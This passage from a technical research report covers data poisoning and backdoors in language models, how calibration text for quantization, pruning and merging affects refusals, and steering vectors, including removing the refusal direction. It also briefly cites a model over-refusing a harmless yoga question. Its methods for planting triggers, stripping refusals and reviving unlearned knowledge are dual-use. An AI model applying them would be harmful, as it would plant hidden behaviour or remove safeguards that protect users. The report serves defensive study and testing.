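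The same reasoning applies to another result from Zhang and colleagues. By poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, without a trigger, they made models more likely to favour a chosen product or accept a chosen factual error, and the bias survived alignment training. An ordinary corpus probably has few documents comparing two particular brands of printer, so there is little to outweigh the planted ones.

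These cases suggest that the rule should consider the share of poisoned examples only among training examples that resemble the prompt. When the prompt contains a trigger, or concerns a topic that the clean data hardly mentions, nearly all of those examples are poisoned, even if they make up a tiny fraction of the whole dataset. A broad disposition is harder to shift because a lot of clean data is relevant to it.

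Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text about misbehaving AI systems, around 1% of the total, to the pretraining data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They then tested the model on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions about situations similar to those in the synthetic text, and stayed at 40% on other questions. The synthetic text contained about 13,000 times as many tokens as the 250 documents but had only a small effect, as one would expect if the ordinary text about AI in the corpus also shapes the model's answers.

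However, the same amount of text about well-behaved AI systems had a much larger effect, reducing the rate from 45% to 9%. The simple rule about shares cannot explain this difference. After alignment training, the model trained on the extra text about misbehaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, although Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such text had a lasting bad effect.

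General damage to a model's quality also seems to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without aiming at any particular behaviour. They then compared perplexity on clean text with that of a model trained only on clean data. The relative increase roughly followed

increase ≈ C × (poison share)ᵃ

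where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. With this kind of poison, a tiny share does little damage. A few hundred corrupted documents in a corpus of billions would make no noticeable difference to quality, while a few hundred with a consistent trigger might plant a backdoor.

For someone who reviews training data, "only 0.01% of the data came from an untrusted source" is therefore weak reassurance. It would help more to know how many examples that source supplied, and whether the rest of the data covers the same subjects. (Screening can reduce both numbers, but a hidden trigger is hard to screen for.)

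### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A theoretical account of how much poison a learning system can tolerate comes from Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose that the most efficient possible learner needs at least n clean examples to get a particular prediction right, and that the actual training set has N examples, some of them poisoned. The conjecture is that even the best defence can tolerate at most

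Θ(N / n)

poisoned examples and still get that prediction right. The symbol Θ means "proportional to", with a constant factor that the statement leaves open.

The intuition comes from drawing n examples at random from a training set of N, where n is just enough to learn the task. If m of the N examples are poisoned, the draw will contain n × m / N poisoned ones on average. That number reaches one when m = N / n, and beyond that point a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain a poisoned example. For a task that needs 1,000 examples, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of one million and about 10,000 in a set of ten million, or 0.1% in both cases. The limit is a smaller share for harder tasks, which need more clean examples.

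Wang and his co-authors proved this relationship for a few simple problems, such as matching groups of inputs to their labels, memorising unrelated facts and telling apart overlapping clouds of points. It remains a conjecture for tasks as complex as language. It also assumes a powerful attacker who knows how the clean data is distributed and can remove examples as well as add them.

The conjecture is compatible with the constant-count result, in which the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed about the same as the dataset grew. Under the conjecture, the tolerable number of poisoned documents grows with the dataset, but this is a ceiling for the best possible defence, and ordinary pretraining has no special defence. The largest model in the constant-count experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, equivalent to about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens. If the right response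 to a prompt took 10,000 clean documents to learn (an invented figure), the ceiling would be around 15,000 poisoned ones. An attack with 250 is far below that, so if the conjecture is right, some defence could stop it, though ordinary training might not.

One defence divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. If the conjecture is true, this comes close to the ceiling. A planted example can corrupt only one model, and more data allows more models, so the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. For language models, this would mean training many models, each on a small part of the data, and each would be much weaker than a single model trained on all of it.

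The theory also implies that better defences are possible for learners that need fewer examples. Without a defence, these learners may be easier to attack, since they could learn as quickly from poisoned examples as from clean ones.

### Larger models

Several experiments suggest that larger models learn poison more readily. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on data with 0.5% to 2% poison. Harmful compliance and political bias increased significantly more in larger models. The trend for a code backdoor went in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions were apparently less susceptible. The researchers suggest that this could be because of how Google trained the family, or because its smallest model was unusually vulnerable.

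The agent experiment shows an even steeper rise with model size, from 13.1% to 92.7%. But all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had far more training text relative to its size than the largest, and the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to an attack that made them reveal their private instructions, but found no clear pattern for the other attacks.

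In the 72-model experiment, model size made little difference. The larger models also trained on more clean data, which may have diluted the poison slightly. Souly and colleagues consider it possible that larger models learn the poison more readily and that this offset the dilution. But halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes also changed little, which suggests that both effects are weak for a behaviour as simple as producing gibberish.

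The experiments on pretraining poison used models with at most 13 billion weights. The largest commercial models are much bigger, but there is no evidence that their size would protect them. Larger training sets also draw on more sources, so an attacker has more places to plant poisoned documents, and the number needed may stay about the same.

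## Calibration sets for quantization, pruning and merging

The small datasets in the last three sections were all training data. In this section, "calibration dataset" has its strict meaning of sample text that guides compression and merging. This text usually gives the model no answers to imitate, but it can still affect whether the resulting model refuses harmful requests, because it determines which behaviours the software measures and tries to keep.

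### How sample text guides compression

Most compression methods work through a model one layer at a time. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, and let X hold the activations that enter the layer when the model reads the sample texts. As Williams and Aletras explain, the aim is to find compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the layer's old and new outputs. The compressed weights must also meet a limit, such as 4 bits per weight or half of the weights at zero. X covers only the sample texts, so an error that appears only on other kinds of text adds nothing to the sum.

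GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, first builds a table of how strongly each pair of a layer's inputs occurs together in the sample texts. It then rounds the layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each one to cancel as much of the rounding error on those texts as possible.

Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.6, and the weights have to become whole numbers. When both inputs are 1, the output should be 1.2. Simple rounding turns both weights into 1, which gives 2. If the two inputs are always equal in the sample texts, GPTQ rounds the first weight up to 1, lowers the second by 0.4 to compensate, and then rounds the resulting 0.2 to 0. The output is then 1, which is much closer to 1.2. But a prompt that activates only the second input should produce 0.6 and instead produces 0. The correction relies on a pattern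 in the sample texts and can increase the error where that pattern doesn't hold.

AWQ, another quantization method, protects the weights that handle large inputs. It measures the average size of each input on the sample texts, multiplies the weights for large inputs by some factor, and divides those inputs by the same factor. The two changes cancel out before rounding, but the enlarged weights usually lose less accuracy when rounded. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Doubling it first gives 0.68, which rounds to 0.7 and is equivalent to 0.35 because its input is halved. AWQ tries several scaling strengths and keeps the one with the smallest output error on the sample texts.

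Wanda, a pruning method, uses the texts in the simplest way. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its score for the weight in row i and column j as

score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂

The second factor is the norm of input j, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens in the sample. Wanda compares the weights within each row, sets those with the lowest scores to zero and leaves the rest alone. (SparseGPT, a slower pruning method, also adjusts the remaining weights, much as GPTQ does.)

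The table shows an invented row of four weights, two of which Wanda has to remove. Input D becomes active when a request sounds harmful.

| Input | Size of weight | Norm on general text | Score on general text | Norm on refusal text | Score on refusal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 8 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 12 | 3.6 |

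When calibrated on general text, Wanda removes C and D, and this row no longer responds to harmful requests. When calibrated on refusal text, it keeps D and removes B and C, so the row loses whatever B contributed to other tasks. A real model would spread the signal over many inputs and layers, so pruning would weaken it rather than delete it.

### Effects on general ability

Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, compressed five open models using several kinds of sample text. The real text came from web pages and Wikipedia articles. The rest was synthetic textbooks and stories from a larger model, text written by the model being compressed, and tokens drawn at random from that model's vocabulary. The table shows average accuracy on standard tasks for the smallest model, Gemma 2B, which scored 60.7% before compression.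 Each figure is an average over five separate samples.

| Method | Web pages | Wikipedia | Synthetic textbooks and stories | Model's own text | Random tokens | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 59.3% | 0.6 points |
| GPTQ | 58.7% | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 57.9% | 2.0 points |
| SparseGPT | 49.7% | 48.3% | 47.7% | 50.8% | 43.4% | 7.5 points |
| Wanda | 44.2% | 44.8% | 44.5% | 45.2% | 42.1% | 3.2 points |

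(Rounding explains the gaps that seem to be off by 0.1.)

The choice of text mattered more for pruning than for quantization, probably because 4-bit rounding keeps an approximation of every weight while pruning deletes half of them. Random tokens came last with every method, but no engineer would use them. The difference between web pages and Wikipedia was at most 0.1 points for the two quantization methods, 0.6 for Wanda and 1.4 for SparseGPT.

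Averages over many tasks can hide larger effects on a single task. Williams and Aletras drew ten samples from the same collection of web pages and used each to prune LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions ranged from 66.4% to 73.0% across the samples. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%, although some of that spread is noise because the test is small. Refusal of harmful requests could also vary more than the average does, but neither study measured it.

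### Refusal examples as sample text

Chhabra and Khalili measured how the choice of sample text affects refusals after pruning. They used Wanda to remove half of the weights from two chat models, each time using one of two kinds of sample text. For the refusal text, they took 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, and kept those that Llama 2 7B Chat refused, along with its refusals. The general text was a version of the Alpaca instructions without safety-related prompts. They tested the pruned models on 100 other AdvBench instructions, both as written and with an adversarial suffix, a string added to a request to get past a model's refusals.

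| Model | Sample text | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, with suffix | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Not pruned | 1% | 1% | Not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals | 1% | 4% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | General instructions | 4% | 13% | 61.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Not pruned | 16% | 9% | Not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusals | 17% | 13% | 59.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | General instructions | 17% | 24% | 61.2% |
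| Llama 2 7B | None (pruned by weight size alone) | 60% | 35% | 53.6% |

Two further tests changed how the models sampled their answers. Across all eight comparisons, the attack success rate was higher with general text than with refusal text in seven and equal in one. The refusal text seems to have slightly reduced the models' general ability, as the invented example would suggest, though the difference for Llama 3 is too small to mean much. Pruning by size alone, which uses no text, was far worse than using the wrong text, but it also did more general damage to the model.

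The gap between 4% and 13% is uncertain. With 100 prompts, its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 17 percentage points. The refusal text also came from the same collection as the test prompts, so it may have preserved refusals of requests worded like those in AdvBench better than refusals in general. A test on requests from another source would show whether it did.

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models by strengthening the refusal direction in the weights of one layer. This direction is a pattern in a model's activations associated with refusing. For Llama 3 pruned with general text, the repair lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by about a sixth, without noticeably changing scores on general tests. Pruning with refusal text instead of general text had a much larger effect.

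### Quantization that includes fine-tuning

Some quantization methods also train the model, so their "calibration set" can do everything that fine-tuning data can. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration texts with different levels of risk on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B. The results seem to show that harmful calibration text ruins a quantized model's safety. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 2 at 4 bits.

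| Method | After ordinary conversations | After ten harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without quantization | Not reported | 50.0% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 85.3% |

All three named methods fine-tune the model on the text. In the first row, ten harmful examples raise the rate from 0.3% to 50.0% without quantization, so fine-tuning alone could account for most of the increase. The remaining 21 to 35 points might come from quantization or from differences in how the methods train. The comparison is also rough because Chen and colleagues probably reused old results for the first row. Their rates for 10, 50 and 100 examples are the same three numbers that Qi and colleagues published in 2023, with the last two swapped.

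AWQ was the only one of the four methods in the main comparison that doesn't fine-tune. Chen and colleagues list it as needing no dataset, but it does use sample text, which they never varied. Their main results give Llama 2 an attack success rate of 0.3% originally and 42.4% after AWQ, but these figures come from different tests. The 42.4% comes from a test that changes the model's sampling settings to get past its refusals. With the same settings, the unquantized model had a rate of 25.1%, so quantization added about 17 points. With other settings, it added as little as 4.5 points.

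Attacks also succeeded more often when models were quantized to fewer bits. In a separate comparison, the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 quantized with AWQ was 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 bits, 29.5% at 3 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. The rate rose similarly with AQLM and LLM-QAT, and it reached 82.0% with QLoRA at 2 bits.

Q-resafe is a method for making quantization safer. It trains the quantized model to prefer the original model's answers over its own answers to the same prompts, and changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. When the text included ten harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 13.5%. A version without training kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. Its attack success rate in the sampling test was 25.0%, practically the same as the unquantized model's.

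### Changing the objective instead of the text

The ordinary objective treats every change in a layer's output alike, whether it affects a refusal or a comma. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, replaced it with one that rewards the software for keeping what alignment training changed. In simplified form, the software minimises

distance(aligned model, quantized model) − 0.75 × distance(pretrained model, quantized model)

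Each distance measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one. The second pushes it away from the model before alignment training, and uses only the 500 tokens whose probabilities changed most during that training. The researchers used the same 128 Wikipedia passages throughout, which included no safety examples.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, before quantization. With both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, it scored between 57.2 and 58.0 using three ordinary objectives and 60.1 using the new one. The new objective gave slightly worse perplexity (8.41, compared with 8.28 to 8.37). The 60.1 may slightly overstate the gain, because it came from the best of five strengths tried (0.75), and the other four gave scores between 58.1 and 59.0. The advantage over the next-best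 method was also smaller for Llama 2 7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2 7B (0.3 points). SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean more refusals.

A larger effect appears in Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, which is about social bias. The sample text consists of 4,212 pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. If X₀ and X₁ are the activations for the two sentences, the method minimises

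‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖² + α‖Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first two terms are GPTQ's usual error. The third penalises the layer for producing different outputs for the two sentences, and α sets the size of the penalty. Before rounding, the method also shifts the weights to reduce this difference.

The researchers gave ordinary GPTQ the same sentence pairs, so only the objective differed. The table shows accuracy on UnQover, a set of questions that invite a stereotyped answer but give no evidence for one, so the right answer is always "unknown".

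| Model | Unquantized | GPTQ | Fair-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.7% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 34.6% | 32.1% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B (base model) | 24.9% | 27.6% | 26.7% |

Ordinary GPTQ preserved this behaviour poorly in Llama, whose score fell by half even though the sample text was all about stereotypes. With the new objective, three models ended up clearly less biased on this test than before compression, after ordinary GPTQ, or both. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 23 points better than its unquantized version, so its behaviour was changed rather than preserved.

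The penalty needs careful tuning. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 took Mistral's score to 75.5%, but at 0.5 the score dropped to 39.5%, and accuracy on a common-sense test fell to 54.8%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary GPTQ. Improvements on other bias tests were smaller and less consistent.

The two experiments show that changing the objective can have a large effect when the text stays the same. They don't show that the objective always matters more than the text, since Wee and colleagues used only one set of passages and Chhabra and Khalili got a sizeable effect by changing only the text. Still, an engineer who adds refusal examples and keeps the ordinary objective is only optimizing for a closer match to the original outputs on those examples.

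### Good scores with lost refusals

A quantized model can be very good at ordinary tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used a judge model to rate answers to 220 prose, code and mathematics prompts on a seven-point scale. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B was equivalent to the original to within 0.3 points. A developer might reasonably release the 4-bit version based on this result alone.

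Refusal rates can fall without lowering such scores. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested both quality and safety on 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven were 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ. In seven of those, a standard measure of text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 12 percentage points.

| Model | Method | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
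|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Judging errors are unlikely to explain this. A second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on about 90% of them, and no case that was dangerous under the first judge became safe under the second. The smallest models had the largest losses, and no model tested had more than about 7 billion weights, so much larger ones may do better.

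Rounding to 4 bits doesn't always have this effect. Kadadekar also tested models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. At 4 and 5 bits, the judged refusal rate never changed by more than 2.7 points. Kadadekar did not compare sample texts, so we can't tell from this study whether better text would have preserved refusals in the AWQ and GPTQ models.

These results also conflict with Chhabra and Khalili's explanation for why quantized models tend to be safer than pruned ones, which was that quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged while pruning moved it. Kadadekar found the direction nearly unchanged in every quantized model tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. In Chhabra and Khalili's experiments, calibrating on refusal text moved the direction further than calibrating on general text, yet produced safer models. Checking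 the direction therefore can't replace testing whether a model refuses.

Quantization can also undo safeguards that depend on a model lacking certain knowledge. Wee and colleagues cite a study in which quantization restored up to 83% of the information that unlearning had removed. This is plausibly because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase such small changes.

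### How a small set picks the mixture in a merge

In merging, sample text has a different job. With one specialised model, the merging formula from the first section reduces to

merged weights = base weights + λ × (specialist weights − base weights)

At λ = 0 the result is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the specialist. The software tries different values of λ, measures how well each mixture does on the sample texts, and keeps the best one. The best mixture may be the one that gives the most correct answers. In *Expert Merging*, it is the one whose activations and outputs most resemble each specialist's on that specialist's own texts.

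Suppose the base model is a chat model that refuses harmful requests, and the specialist is a version trained on mathematics that has lost many of its refusals. These figures are invented:

| λ | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 92% | 83% |
| 1 | 78% | 40% | 59% |

A sample set of only mathematics problems leads to choosing λ = 1, which gives the highest accuracy, 78%. Because the set doesn't measure refusals, the choice would be the same whether the specialist refused 98% of harmful requests or none. A set that counts refusals and mathematical accuracy equally leads to choosing λ = 0.5, which lowers accuracy by 4 points but keeps most of the refusals.

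When a merging method matches activations, the target activations for any harmful requests in the calibration set have to come from a model that still refuses them. If they come from the specialist, the software will favour mixtures that comply as the specialist does.

In an early study of this problem, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods passed on a specialist model's misalignment along with its skills. To address this, they generated safety examples and included them in the data used to set the mixing coefficients, so that the merging procedure maximised alignment along with the other skills.

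Later methods look for the parts of the model where safety and skill conflict. *SafeMERGE* (2025) starts with a fine-tuned model and finds the layers whose changes point away from those associated with safe behaviour. It mixes only those layers with the corresponding layers of a safer model, so most of the task training can remain. *LED-Merging* (2025) works at a finer scale. It uses gradients, which estimate how much each weight affects the answers, to locate the neurons that matter for safety and for each task, then keeps their updates from interfering with each other.

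*LSSF* (2025) extracts a compact set of weight changes that carry a model's safety training and adds them to a fine-tuned model. Its results level off at 64 calibration examples. Such a small number is plausible because the examples only help to locate changes that alignment training has already made, and don't have to teach the model to refuse.

### Whether sample text steers values

For quantization and pruning with the ordinary objective, the evidence suggests that the sample text mainly determines which of the original model's behaviors survive. Refusal text helped the pruned Llama models stay close to their original attack success rates but did not make them clearly safer than before pruning. This fits the objective, which always uses the original model's outputs as the target. If the original model refuses a request, those outputs contain nothing that would train the copy to comply,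 and poor sample text can only make the copy less faithful.

A compressed model that copies the original imperfectly can still have different values, as this report defines them, because a user who asks it for something dangerous gets the same answer whether training or compression removed the refusal. None of these experiments tested calibration text chosen to destroy refusals while leaving everything else intact, so the worst case for compression is unknown.

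Sample text has more influence when the method does more than reproduce the original model's behavior. When quantization includes fine-tuning, ten harmful examples can remove most refusals. *Fair-GPTQ* adds a bias penalty to the quantization objective, and a few thousand sentence pairs were enough to make one model much less biased than the original. Someone could presumably write a penalty that increases bias instead. In merging, sample text has an intermediate influence, since it can determine whether the merge favors a source model that refuses or one that doesn't.

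### Checks on the compressed or merged model

The first check is to run the refusal test on the exact file that people will use and compare the result with the original model's. A good result for the original is weak evidence that a 4-bit copy will do well. Kadadekar cites work showing that an attacker can prepare a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization. The test needs about 400 prompts, as calculated earlier, and they need to come from a different collection than any refusal examples in the sample text.

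A judge model should read the answers, because keyword matching can fail badly on compressed models. Kadadekar found that the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart for one 4-bit version of Mistral 7B. Chhabra and Khalili relied on keywords, which is another reason to treat their percentages with caution. The tester should also repeat some prompts with different sampling settings, because Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the original and quantized models depended heavily on those settings.

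A developer with dozens of compressed versions could use a quick screen to decide which to test first. Kadadekar noticed that when a model had lost refusals, it also tended to vary the opening words of those that remained. An index based on this and similar signs flagged all ten dangerous versions in the study and marked 23 of the other 35 as low risk. Its cut-offs came from the same models, so it would need recalibrating for others, and versions with low scores would still need testing.

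Anyone compressing a model can repeat the compression from the original with two or three other random samples of text and compare the refusal rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the choice of sample affects that model's refusals, and adding refusal examples is worth trying. The tests of ability should cover every language and subject that users will need. In Kaplan's study, 3-bit rounding lowered scores by 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. If developers tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the original model, the tester should check that it has not come back.

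For a merged model, the tester should run the refusal test on the merged model and on each model that went into it. This shows whether a loss of refusals came from a specialist or from the mixing. As with fine-tuned models, some harmful requests should imitate the format of each specialist's training data, such as a word problem for the mathematics model. The tester should also find out which examples were used to set the mixing numbers and which model supplied the targets for those examples. If the examples covered only mathematics, nothing in the merging process protected the refusals.

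## Steering vectors computed from a few prompts

Compression and merging produce new weights, whereas steering only adds a vector to a model's activations. An engineer computes that vector from a set of contrasting prompts, which is the calibration dataset here. This dataset can be very small and still change what a model refuses and endorses, though often not in the way the engineer intended.

### Averaging, subtracting and adding

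To make prompts that contrast in one behaviour, many studies use the same two-choice question twice and append a different answer each time. The software records the activations at one chosen layer and token, and the steering vector is

v = (average activations with the behaviour) − (average activations without it)

During use, the software replaces the layer's activations h with

h + αv

where α is the strength, which is negative when the aim is to weaken the behaviour.

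A real layer has thousands of activations per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the behaviour is admitting uncertainty and the engineer has three pairs of prompts.

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, −2) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (2, 4) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (3, 5) | (3, −3) |
| Average | (5, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, −2) |

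The steering vector is (3, −2). If a new prompt produces activations of (2, 3), steering at a strength of 0.5 changes them to (3.5, 2), and at a strength of −0.5 to (0.5, 4). The software adds the same vector whatever the prompt is about, which makes the method simple but causes many of its problems.

### The refusal direction

The best-known steering vector controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. Doing this at every layer and at several token positions gave them many candidate vectors. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to pick the vector that controlled refusal best. The procedure used 320 prompts in total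 and no examples of harmful answers.

Adding the chosen vector made the models refuse even harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

In 2025, Chhabra and Khalili repeated the procedure with the same numbers of prompts on pruned and quantized versions of two Llama models. They found a single direction that controlled refusal in every version, including those that had become less safe.

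A single direction can work well for controlling refusal, but it doesn't fully describe how a model decides to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks that the model can't do or that the user hasn't specified properly. Yet steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing bad requests and answering good ones. The paper's explanation is that the different kinds share a common core and differ mainly in the style of the refusal.

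### How many prompts a vector needs

Steering vectors are more stable when computed from more prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from random samples of different sizes. Vectors for the same behaviour varied widely between samples of 5 to 30 prompts, but were nearly identical with 200 to 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

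A vector computed from very few prompts can still have much of the effect of one computed from a larger set. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors computed from 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples with vectors computed from all 144. The simple difference of averages kept a relatively large part of its effect with few examples, while several methods that train their vectors needed more. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the study averaged over 50 concepts, and an average can stay steady while individual vectors vary. The difference of averages also had a small effect to begin with in this study, and it is easier to retain most of a small effect.

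In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from prompts that contained up to 128 worked examples before the final question. After they scaled all the vectors to the same length, the one from prompts with no worked examples had the strongest effect. The experiment varied the length of the prompts, not the number averaged, so it doesn't show whether ten prompts are better than a hundred.

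Researchers can also learn a vector by optimisation, adjusting it in many small steps until the model gives the desired answers while the model's weights stay fixed. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised vectors on a single example. As with fine-tuning, the number of examples understates the amount of fitting.

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, require even less input from the user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure turns a plain-language description of a character trait into a vector. The vector is again a difference between two averages. Another team built ten such vectors from the Big Five model of personality, one for each end of each dimension, and showed that they could be combined arithmetically. The user may supply only one sentence, but the vector also depends on the contrasting text that the procedure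 generates, so a reviewer would need to see that text too.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on two chat models with 40 sets of two-choice questions, and measured how far each vector shifted the model towards the intended answer on each question. The shifts varied greatly, and in several sets nearly half went in the wrong direction.

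Braun and colleagues found the same in 36 sets of questions. On average, steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Fewer than a third of the model's choices would have flipped, because an answer can become less likely without the choice changing. They computed each vector from 250 samples, enough to make it stable, so collecting thousands more would probably not have prevented the failures.

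A better explanation is that some behaviours have no single direction. The three differences in the table above all point roughly the same way. If they had instead been (5, −2), (−3, 6) and (7, −10), the average would still be (3, −2), but the second difference would point almost the opposite way (cosine similarity −0.87). Adding the average would then push prompts like the second pair away from the intended behaviour. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the more closely the individual differences agreed with their average, the larger the effect was and the fewer questions moved the wrong way. An engineer can check this agreement before steering anything, and the calculation takes little compute.

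Some vectors also pick up irrelevant features of the prompts. Tan and colleagues sensibly balanced their data so that the intended answer was "A" as often as "B", but one vector still worked better when the intended answer was "B" and another when it was "A".

Steering vectors also worked less well on average when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They usually still had the intended effect, but a few failed. The vectors transferred best between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

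All these tests used older models and two-choice questions, so the exact failure rates may not carry over to ordinary conversation with a current model. But a vector's effect probably still varies from prompt to prompt, so a report that a vector "increases honesty" should give the spread as well as the average.

### Unintended changes to refusals

A vector can work as intended and still weaken a model's safeguards. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness, none chosen for any connection with refusal. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both as written and with simple wording meant to get past refusals.

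Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. For plainly worded requests, the changes were usually under 15 points, and with 100 prompts, some of the smaller ones could be due to chance. But steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the success rate of plain requests from 4% to 42%.

A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering towards it would affect refusals. Steering towards flattery tended to make models comply more, as expected. But a vector for hostility to gay and transgender people pointed partly in the same direction as refusal and tended to make models refuse more. A tester who looked only at refusals might conclude that this vector had improved the model.

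The overlap between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the effects much better. In the two-number example, suppose the refusal direction is (0, 1), so a higher second number means a stronger tendency to refuse. Adding (3, −2) to encourage uncertainty then also reduces that tendency by 2. Li and colleagues measured the overlap as the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the refusal direction. For five of the six models, the correlation between this similarity and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 under the type of attack that showed the effect most clearly. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no clear relationship.

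One remedy is to remove the overlap from the steering vector, which would turn (3, −2) into (3, 0). Li and colleagues found that this reduced the damage, but two members of the team later found it unreliable. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) replaced the standard refusal direction with one learned by software for each steering vector. They searched for a direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, keep the intended effect of steering, and cause no extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows average attack success rates across the behaviours and attacks they tested.

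| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
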